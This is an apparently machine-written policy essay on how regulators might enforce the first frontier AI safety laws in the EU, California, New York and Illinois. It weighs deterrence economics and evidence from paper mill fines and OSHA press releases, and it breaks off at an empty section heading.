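# Choosing an enforcement strategy for the first generation of AI safety rules

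## What do the first AI safety rules require, and who enforces them?

An enforcement strategy is a regulator's rule for deciding which firms to check, what to do about violations and in what order. Environmental, workplace-safety and financial regulators have used such strategies for decades. Enforcers of artificial intelligence (AI) law are only now choosing theirs, because the first binding safety rules for developers of advanced AI took effect in August 2025 in the European Union and in January 2026 in California. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The strictest parts of these laws apply to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cover very large-scale harms, such as those from an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

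An enforcer with new powers and a small technical staff has three broad strategies. Exemplary prosecution means bringing a public case against one of the worst offenders so that other firms take notice. A sweep means checking all or most firms under a rule at about the same time, on the same questions. Cooperative escalation means starting with dialogue and advice, and moving to harsher measures only against firms that do not respond. These measures form the enforcement pyramid, which runs from persuasion at the base to closure or market withdrawal at the top. How well each strategy can work depends in part on what the law requires of firms and what the enforcer may do to those that fail to comply.

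### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation that has taken effect in stages since 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Under the legal test described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a general-purpose model must show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into various "downstream" systems, meaning products that other companies build on it. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the obvious examples.

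The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the basic duties of every such provider. The provider must document certain information about its model and give that information to the authorities or to downstream companies. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it trained the model on.

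Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, because those models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's examples of this risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first test of whether a model qualifies is how much computing power was used to train it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, and adds that the Commission can designate models below it case by case. Beyond the basic duties, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

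These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Nobody could enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI providers, gained its formal powers.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence. The office can begin with an information request, a formal demand that a firm hand over documents or answer questions. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access, if necessary to the source code. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply or reduce the risk and, in the extreme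 case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act also allows structured dialogue and negotiated commitments during this process.

Breaking these rules can lead to fines, but sources disagree about their size. Christoph gives a ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for most breaches, and a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for providers that ignore an information request or refuse access. However, *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated version, sets a single ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling applies to breaches of the Act's substantive rules, unanswered or misleadingly answered information requests, refused access and ignored corrective measures. The Act does have a 1% tier, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places in Article 99(5). It applies to firms that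 give incorrect information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

A provider that stonewalls the AI Office risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects a systemic risk, and the AI Office can prove stonewalling without knowing much about AI. Fining still takes time because the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

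The Act states its duties broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office developed with providers and other interested parties, is a voluntary and more concrete way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not. According to Christoph, signatories can expect increased trust under the Commission's guidelines, while other providers should expect to receive more information requests and to supply more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign still has all its duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them.

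### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, succeeds a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the newer bill "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large frontier developer also has, together with its affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve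 a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The main requirement is that each large frontier developer write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services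 summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The legislature did not set how safe a developer must be. According to the committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. But large developers must also "comply with" their own frameworks, so each company in effect writes part of the rule that binds it. A large developer that breaks its framework violates state law, just as it would by failing to publish one.

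Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They do not have to report most near misses, because three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

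Only the attorney general can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but the committee reports that the legislature dropped both to meet opponents' concerns. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but isn't subject to that penalty. SB 53 itself doesn't give the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect or test models, so they depend on published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and any general investigative powers they have under state law.

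### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws share the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, but differ in some details that affect enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, where the Californian text has only "describes". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred, so they cannot easily extend the deadline by delaying their own conclusion.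 A new office within the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and developers need its approval to depart from the quarterly schedule for risk summaries. The office can also make rules, which no Californian agency can do for the content of frameworks.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which shares New York's 72-hour deadline and adds an audit requirement that neither of the other states has. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).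 A large developer must also file a current disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

New York and Illinois let their attorneys general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Even the higher figure is 0.6% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

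| Law | Enforcers | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose AI) | AI Office of the European Commission | Demand information; evaluate models; require corrective measures; restrict, withdraw or recall a model; impose fines | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; same ceiling for withheld information or access | 2 August 2026 |
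| California, SB 53 | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general sues; Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general; office within the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general sues; the office makes rules and reviews reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
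| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Attorney general; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Attorney general sues; the agency administers the Act and receives disclosure statements, incident reports and audit reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

### Federal bills that could override the state laws

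The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws, and the state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against what it regards as excessive and fragmented state regulation of AI. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone would use the order to challenge the three frontier laws.

The larger uncertainty is whether Congress will suspend the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws of this type for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the wording could cover all three frontier laws. The draft would also set federal requirements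 for frontier models.

A bill under negotiation by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would go further, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. In mid-September 2026, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

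Neither draft is law, but Congress could preempt a state's statute before a long case opened in 2027 ends. That risk gives a state attorney general a reason to prefer quick measures over slow ones. SB 53 addresses part of the problem by giving way where federal law preempts it and by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's.

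### Publishing, reporting and managing risk

These laws impose three kinds of duties: to publish or file something, to report an event, and to manage a risk adequately. Checking compliance takes very different work for each kind.

Publishing duties are the easiest to check. They include the EU's technical documentation and training summaries, California's frameworks and transparency reports, and the disclosure statements in Illinois. An official can check online in an afternoon whether a developer has posted a framework and whether it touches on all ten topics. Someone still has to judge when a summary is "sufficiently detailed", but the official can compare several companies' documents.

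Reporting duties are harder to enforce in one respect, because the enforcer may never learn that an incident happened. The laws therefore protect employees who speak up, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Companies can also dispute whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. Once the facts are known, though, the enforcer mostly has to check whether the incident was reported on time.

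Compliance with risk-management duties is harder to judge. The clearest example of such a duty is the EU requirement to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Senate's duty of care would be another. Suppose a developer tests a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, finds some ability, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and releases the model. To decide whether that was adequate, an enforcer has to know whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, whether the filter holds against a determined user, and how much remaining danger is acceptable. None of the four laws specifies the answers, and experience won't provide them quickly because the harms are rare. A company with poor safeguards may go years without an incident and have the same record as a careful competitor.

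California makes developers liable for breaking their own frameworks, which falls somewhere between requiring them to publish and requiring them to manage risk. If a developer promises to run a named test before every release, the enforcer only has to establish whether it did. But if it promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the enforcer has to judge whether they were adequate, which is much harder. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since breaches of precise commitments are the easiest to prove in court. A developer could in principle publish a thin framework, follow it and face no penalty. New York's "in detail" requirement and rulemaking power look like partial remedies, as do the Illinois audits, although an auditor will have the same trouble as an attorney general in checking compliance with a vague framework.

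The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, regulators can later learn from the published frameworks what adequate practice looks like.

### The choice before the enforcers

The laws leave the choice of strategy open but give some enforcers more tools than others. SB 53 allows penalties only through a lawsuit, which suits exemplary prosecution. The AI Office has a nearly complete enforcement pyramid, and Wilson Sonsini reports that the office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues." It could instead start with a sweep. Christoph suggests sending every signatory of the Code of Practice an information request asking it to show how it meets its commitments. In Illinois, yearly audits by private firms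 will amount to a standing sweep.

Enforcers have to decide which strategy, or sequence of strategies, best builds compliance capacity while they are still learning the technology themselves. Compliance capacity is a firm's ability to do what a rule requires, which includes staff, tests, records, internal checks and the authority to act on them. Enforcers should find it fairly easy to win a case over a missing document, but other developers may learn little from it beyond the need to file on time. Developers would learn far more from a case over inadequate safeguards, which an enforcer could well lose at present.

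## Do firms break rules because they will not comply or because they cannot?

A developer that releases a model without adequate safety tests may have decided that the tests would take too long, or it may not have known how to run them. A heavier threat should change the decision in the first case, but in the second it would not give the developer the people, methods or clearer rule it needs. Exemplary prosecution therefore makes most sense when firms choose to break the rules, and the advice at the base of the enforcement pyramid makes most sense when they are trying to comply and failing. A sweep suits an enforcer that does not yet know why firms are breaking the rules.

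### The deterrence calculation

The case for treating violations as choices comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed how a government should set the probability of catching and convicting offenders and the size of the punishment. In the version that later writers applied to companies, a firm complies when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that an enforcer detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the firm gains by violating. The law professor Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gives an example. If a violation is worth $1 million and the chance of punishment is 25%, the fine has to reach $4 million just to cancel the gain.

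The penalties in the new AI laws look very different when put into this formula. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

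Suppose a new model will raise OpenAI's revenue by 1%, or $500 million a year, and a required test would delay the release by a week. Skipping the test would bring in about $9.6 million.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI needs to earn it | Expected penalty at a 10% chance of punishment | Chance of punishment needed to cancel a $9.6 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
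| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| EU AI Act | About $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million | 0.64% |

On these assumptions, a single Californian penalty would not deter the violation even if punishment were certain, while the EU fine would deter it even if the chance of punishment were only about 1 in 156. These figures are rough, because revenue overstates the gain by ignoring the cost of serving customers, and the EU would use the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company is lower than its current annual rate. The Californian total could be higher because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum per violation without saying how to count violations. If a court treated fifty skipped tests as fifty violations, the maximum would be $50 million, and a 19% chance of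 punishment would cancel the gain.

A violation can also cost a firm more than the fine. A fuller condition is p × (F + L) > G, where L covers everything else the firm loses when it is caught, such as sales lost to delayed releases and departing customers. For a large provider in Europe, L could exceed F. If EU customers supplied a fifth of a provider's $50 billion revenue, an order withdrawing its main model for two months would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine.

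Reputational damage is harder to quantify. In 1978 the US government ordered Ford to recall its 1971 Pinto cars because some had exploded in collisions. Ford had already changed the design in later models, yet it lost sales of new Pintos worth far more than the recall. But Pinto buyers feared for their own lives. The likely victims of an AI-assisted biological attack are mostly strangers to the developer's customers, so those customers may keep buying the most capable model. Coffee also doubted that stigma hurts a corporation as much as it hurts a convicted executive. This was one reason he wanted prosecutors to pursue both, but SB 53 penalizes only the developer.

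More recent writers are even more pessimistic about penalties for large firms. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that technology companies have reason to treat enforcement as a manageable cost of doing business, and that settlements typically let them commission expensive audits without fixing the causes of harm. Coffee (2021) remarked that cash fines now seem mainly to raise a firm's share price, presumably because investors had feared a worse outcome.

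### When the necessary fine is more than the firm can pay

The formula implies that an enforcer can make up for a low chance of detection with a larger fine. Coffee's 1981 article showed that this fails when the necessary fine exceeds the firm's wealth, a problem he called the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company with $10 million in total wealth could gain $1 million from a violation. If the chance of punishment is 8%, the fine must reach $12.5 million to deter the company, which is more than it can pay. Similarly, a small company fears a $5 million fine no more than a $500,000 one if either would bankrupt it.

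For large AI developers the trap hardly matters at present, because the law caps fines far below what these firms could pay. It could still affect the largest firms if the gain from a violation were very large and detection very unlikely. Deterring a violation worth $1 billion with a 2% chance of punishment would take a fine of $50 billion, a full year of OpenAI's revenue.

Smaller providers in Europe are much closer to the limit. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the EU ceiling is the fixed €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could face a fine equal to three-quarters of that amount. Investors' money might cover it, but a company near insolvency has little reason to fear a second fine. Coffee's remedy was an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash, but none of the four AI laws provides for one.

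Enforcers cannot change the maximum penalty, but they can raise the probability of detection. Coffee's account of why that probability tends to be low applies well to AI. A price-fixing conspiracy tends to leak because it involves several firms, many employees and visible price movements. A safety violation can stay inside one company, its victims may never learn who harmed them, and the people responsible can often tell themselves they made a reasonable judgement. Someone who does not think of a decision as a violation will also estimate the risk of punishment as close to zero, however large the fine.

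### Three pictures of the violating firm

That last possibility falls outside simple deterrence. In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz drew on interviews with American inspectors and company managers to describe three ways of seeing firms that break rules.

The calculating firm, the one in Becker's formula, breaks a rule when it expects to profit from doing so, and the remedy is deterrence. The principled objector breaks a rule that it considers unreasonable, and the remedy is negotiation, which may end with the firm accepting the rule or the regulator adjusting it. The incompetent firm is willing to comply but fails because its managers do not know the rule, have not organised the work or have not supervised the staff, and the remedy is education.

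Kagan and Scholz argued that enforcement based on any single explanation of why firms break rules does harm when a violation has a different cause. Heavy penalties can turn a confused firm into a hostile one, and patient advice gives a calculating firm more time to profit from its violation. Their interviews came from an unsystematic sample, but one of their cases is hard to explain by deterrence alone. Inspectors visited three large oil refineries in the same part of California almost every day, so all three faced a similar chance of detection. According to enforcement officials, the refineries' violation rates still differed sharply.

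Outsiders have difficulty telling the three apart, partly because a manager who broke a rule to save money can later come up with a principled objection to it. AI developers can easily find such objections. For example, a provider that doubts that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has a sincere reason to think the systemic-risk duties are pointless, but it also saves money by neglecting them.

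Scholz later spent years testing the deterrence model on American workplaces and taxpayers. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) lists four assumptions of the simple model: firms know everything relevant and maximise profit, statutes define violations clearly, legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and agencies detect violations as well as their budgets allow. At least two of these assumptions plainly do not hold for the first AI laws, because their risk-management duties are vague and their enforcers are still learning to recognise violations.

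Scholz found that workplaces became safer after the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspected and penalised them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. If managers had been breaking rules because the savings outweighed the fines, larger fines should have worked better. Scholz argues that busy managers overlook hazards until something such as an inspection draws their attention, and then fix them because they do not want to pay for an accident.

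There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to AI. OSHA's fines were tiny, so we cannot infer from this result how firms would respond to a fine of 3% of turnover. The explanation also depends on managers having their own reasons to avoid an accident, and an AI developer would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. However, Scholz warned that inattention is most likely where signs of danger are rare and hard to interpret, and that companies usually discover an innovation's commercial value long before anyone understands its harms. Both are true of advanced AI, so some violations will probably be honest oversights, even at companies that employ many safety researchers.

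Survey evidence from Danish farming supports the same conclusion. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) separated farmers' calculated motives for complying, such as fear of a fine, from normative ones, such as a sense of duty, and social ones, such as the wish for other people's approval. Duty and approval together mattered as much as calculation, and awareness of the rules was also critical. Formal inspections helped up to a point, but coercion by inspectors could backfire. In *Street-level Bureaucrats and Regulatory Deterrence*, a later chapter on the same rules, Winter and May (2015) found that awareness also influenced how far inspectors could deter farmers.

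Lawyers at OpenAI and Google know that the AI Act exists, but engineers there may not know what it requires in a particular case. A Danish farmer who has heard of a numerical limit on fertiliser can easily understand it, whereas an AI developer can read the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks many times without learning how many tests are enough. For AI developers, raising awareness therefore means giving guidance on what counts as compliance, and a regulator has to work that out first.

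### Observable signs of compliance capacity

Enforcers cannot see a firm's motives, but they can check whether it has what it needs to comply. The table divides compliance capacity into parts that an outsider could observe with access to documents and staff.

| Part of compliance capacity | What an outsider could check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff and tests | How many people test for dangerous capabilities, and how much time and computing power they get before a release | Testing finishes after the release or after wide internal use |
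| Incident detection | What the firm monitors, and how long it takes to notice an event and pass it on | Outsiders find most of the incidents |
| Records | Dated test results, release decisions with reasons, and a log of changes to the safety framework | Staff write the justification after the decision |
| Internal checks | An audit team that does not report to the people it audits | No one inside the firm checks whether it follows its framework |
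| Authority to act | A named person or body that can stop a release, and occasions on which it did | Executives can overrule it without giving reasons |

The size of a firm's safety team is weak evidence on its own, because a company can hire a large team and ignore it, much as Georgetown Law describes companies paying for audits and carrying on as before. Evidence that the firm has used its capacity, for example by postponing a release because of a test result, is more convincing.

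The last row also shows why treating a firm as a single actor is too simple. Safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could say that the law required a change. A developer's safety staff may be willing and skilled but still be overruled on release dates. A binding rule itself adds to their capacity to comply, because it gives them authority they lacked.

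### How well developers keep their own commitments

Several groups have scored AI developers against their promises, although none has had the access needed to fill in the whole table. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

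Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical values that someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But some of the signatories develop few models of their own, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so the study is better evidence of what they disclose than of how secure they are.

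*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful assessment for separating unwillingness from inability. It scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

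That gap varies by subject. On risk governance, meaning who decides and who checks, the median company scored 20%, while a company that copied the best practice would score 75%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a maximum acceptable risk and measuring against it, the median company scored 17%, and one that copied the best practice would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

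This is fairly good evidence that the two kinds of failure have different causes. Appointing a senior risk officer doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Banks have them, and Anthropic's framework describes a similar position in detail, yet the median score on this criterion was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. Companies with the money to train frontier models could fill these posts if they wanted to. By contrast, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which suggests that nobody has a good method. Unwillingness may play a part there too, because a company might prefer not to publish the probability of mass death it considers acceptable.

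The scores cover written commitments, not behaviour, so a company may do more or less than it promises. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The specific findings are more informative than the overall grades, which measure compliance poorly because the indicators include a company's policy positions and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor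 transparency.

The clearest of these examples is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Judging whether a model has reached a threshold takes skill, but a company doesn't need that skill to keep the pledge in its policy. These companies are also among those with the most safety expertise, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A developer might sincerely want to pause but fear that a less careful rival would take its place. In the deterrence formula, that fear raises G, the gain from not complying. Enforcing a rule on all the rivals at once would lower G again.

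The index also reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. It had the testers and the tests, so the delay looks like a matter of priorities. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which is a clear lack of capacity. But xAI could afford to train frontier models, and a company that cannot comply now may have chosen earlier not to hire the people it needed to comply.

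The leading developers mostly seem able to meet duties about publication, records and decision-making, so deadlines and penalties are the right response when they fail to. Their failures to measure and limit catastrophic risk more often come from inadequate methods, which a fine cannot fix. Internal documents would often settle a disputed case. They might show that staff proposed a test and executives refused to delay the release for it, which is unwillingness to comply, or that staff tried to build the test and could not make it work, which is inability.

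## Does prosecuting the worst offender change how other firms behave?

Exemplary prosecution is worth the effort only if it also changes what other developers do, even when the evidence against one developer is strong, such as documents showing that executives refused to delay a release for a safety test. The effect of a penalty on firms that did not receive it is called general deterrence, while specific deterrence is the effect on the penalised firm's later behaviour. An enforcer with enough staff for one or two cases a year depends mostly on general deterrence. "Prosecution" here includes civil suits for fines and court orders, because most cases against companies are civil.

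### How one case reaches other firms

A firm that has caused obvious harm is an attractive defendant because judges and the public need little persuading, and the US Environmental Protection Agency picked large, visible polluters for its first suits. But suing the worst offender can fail to deter firms whose violations are less serious. If a developer released a model with no safety testing, a rival that ran half the tests it should have run can conclude that the case doesn't apply to it. A suit against a more typical offender would worry more firms, but it would be harder to win, and the defendant could fairly ask why its competitors weren't sued too.

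The enforcer then has to prove its case, which in an American civil suit usually means showing that its account is more likely than not to be true. It has to obtain internal documents, find expert witnesses and defeat the defendant's attempts to have the case thrown out, which can take years. Staff who work on the case cannot check other firms in the meantime. A settlement is quicker and still brings publicity, but it leaves any disputed point of law without a ruling.

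Other firms must also hear about the case. This is difficult in an industry of thousands of small workplaces, but not among a handful of AI developers whose lawyers read every filing. For those developers, the amount of detail the enforcer publishes matters more. An announcement that a company was fined for inadequate safeguards gives competitors a reason to worry, but a list of the missing safeguards also shows them what to fix.

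Finally, other firms revise their estimate of p, the probability of punishment in the deterrence formula. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new enforcer is strict and punishes 30% of violations, and an 80% chance that it is lax and punishes 2%. The developer's estimate of p is then

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

Now the enforcer punishes a rival's violation. A strict enforcer is much more likely to do that than a lax one, so by Bayes' rule the developer raises its belief that the enforcer is strict from 20% to 0.06 / 0.076, or 79%. Its estimate of p rises to 24%. If the enforcer had not punished the violation, the estimate would have fallen to about 6%.

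The first prosecution can greatly affect how other developers behave, because nobody yet knows how strict the enforcer is. This assumes that they see the violation as similar to one they might commit themselves. The prosecution also changes only their fear of punishment, not their ability to comply.

### Fines at paper mills

Some of the strongest evidence for general deterrence comes from American water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills using data from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited its average monthly discharge of two common pollutants, suspended solids and oxygen-depleting organic waste. The mills reported their own discharge measurements every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited.

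Twenty-three state and federal authorities oversaw the mills. Over the nine years they recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, or about one for every 18 violations. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. The authorities also took 44 formal actions without fines, such as notices of noncompliance, and conducted 2,132 inspections.

Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation changed if the authority had fined any mill in the same state during the previous year. They controlled for the season, production, local unemployment and lasting differences between mills. One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64% in the following year. The mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier studies had looked only at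 specific deterrence, the effect of a fine on the firm that pays it, and that approach would have missed most of the benefit here.

Whether there was a fine mattered more than its size. A fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about another 1%. Formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that official warnings may not be enough, although 44 actions are not many to judge by. The effect of a fine also faded. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27%, which was not statistically significant.

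If authorities imposed fines after unusually bad periods, violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward answer this objection fairly well by showing that runs of violations faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to answer the objection that the result depends on a few places, since eight authorities imposed all 24 fines. The average authority also recorded only about two violations a year, so a 64% reduction means roughly one fewer each year.

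The mills already knew how to comply. Each permit set a numerical discharge limit, the mill measured its discharge against it, and discharges averaged only 35% of the limit. Shimshack and Ward treat violations as choices about production, maintenance and attention, and say that truly accidental ones were unusual. A manager who heard about a fine at another mill could have the treatment equipment serviced the same week.

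### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A penalty may deter violations through fear of the next penalty or through the bad publicity it brings. In 2009, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, began issuing press releases about violators, which gave researchers a way to study the effect of publicity. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020), the policy required a release whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and the industry's trade press.

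*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000 have probably committed similar violations, but the policy required a press release only about the first. If nearby workplaces improve more after fines just above the cutoff than after fines just below it, publicity is the likely reason.

Other workplaces complied substantially better with safety rules and had fewer injuries, which suggests that they had removed real hazards and not just tidied up their records. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as a single press release. Press releases cannot replace inspections, however, because an agency has to inspect a workplace before it has any violations to publicise.

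Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly responses from their workers, who might complain, organise or leave after reading about a dangerous plant nearby. According to an article by the American Economic Association, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect, although workers can now also expose bad practices on social media.

AI developers compete hard for researchers, so they have reason to fear the same pressure. It may be weaker for them, because factory workers face the hazard themselves, while an AI company's staff face roughly the same risk from a catastrophic model as everyone else. The strength of the pressure depends on how many staff care enough about safety to leave over it.

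As at the paper mills, employers seldom had to invent anything to comply. Workplace-safety rules mostly cover hazards with familiar remedies, such as a guard on a machine or a rail around a drop. A small employer may not have known every rule, but it could look up the remedy or hire someone who knew it.

### When the punished firm is a close peer

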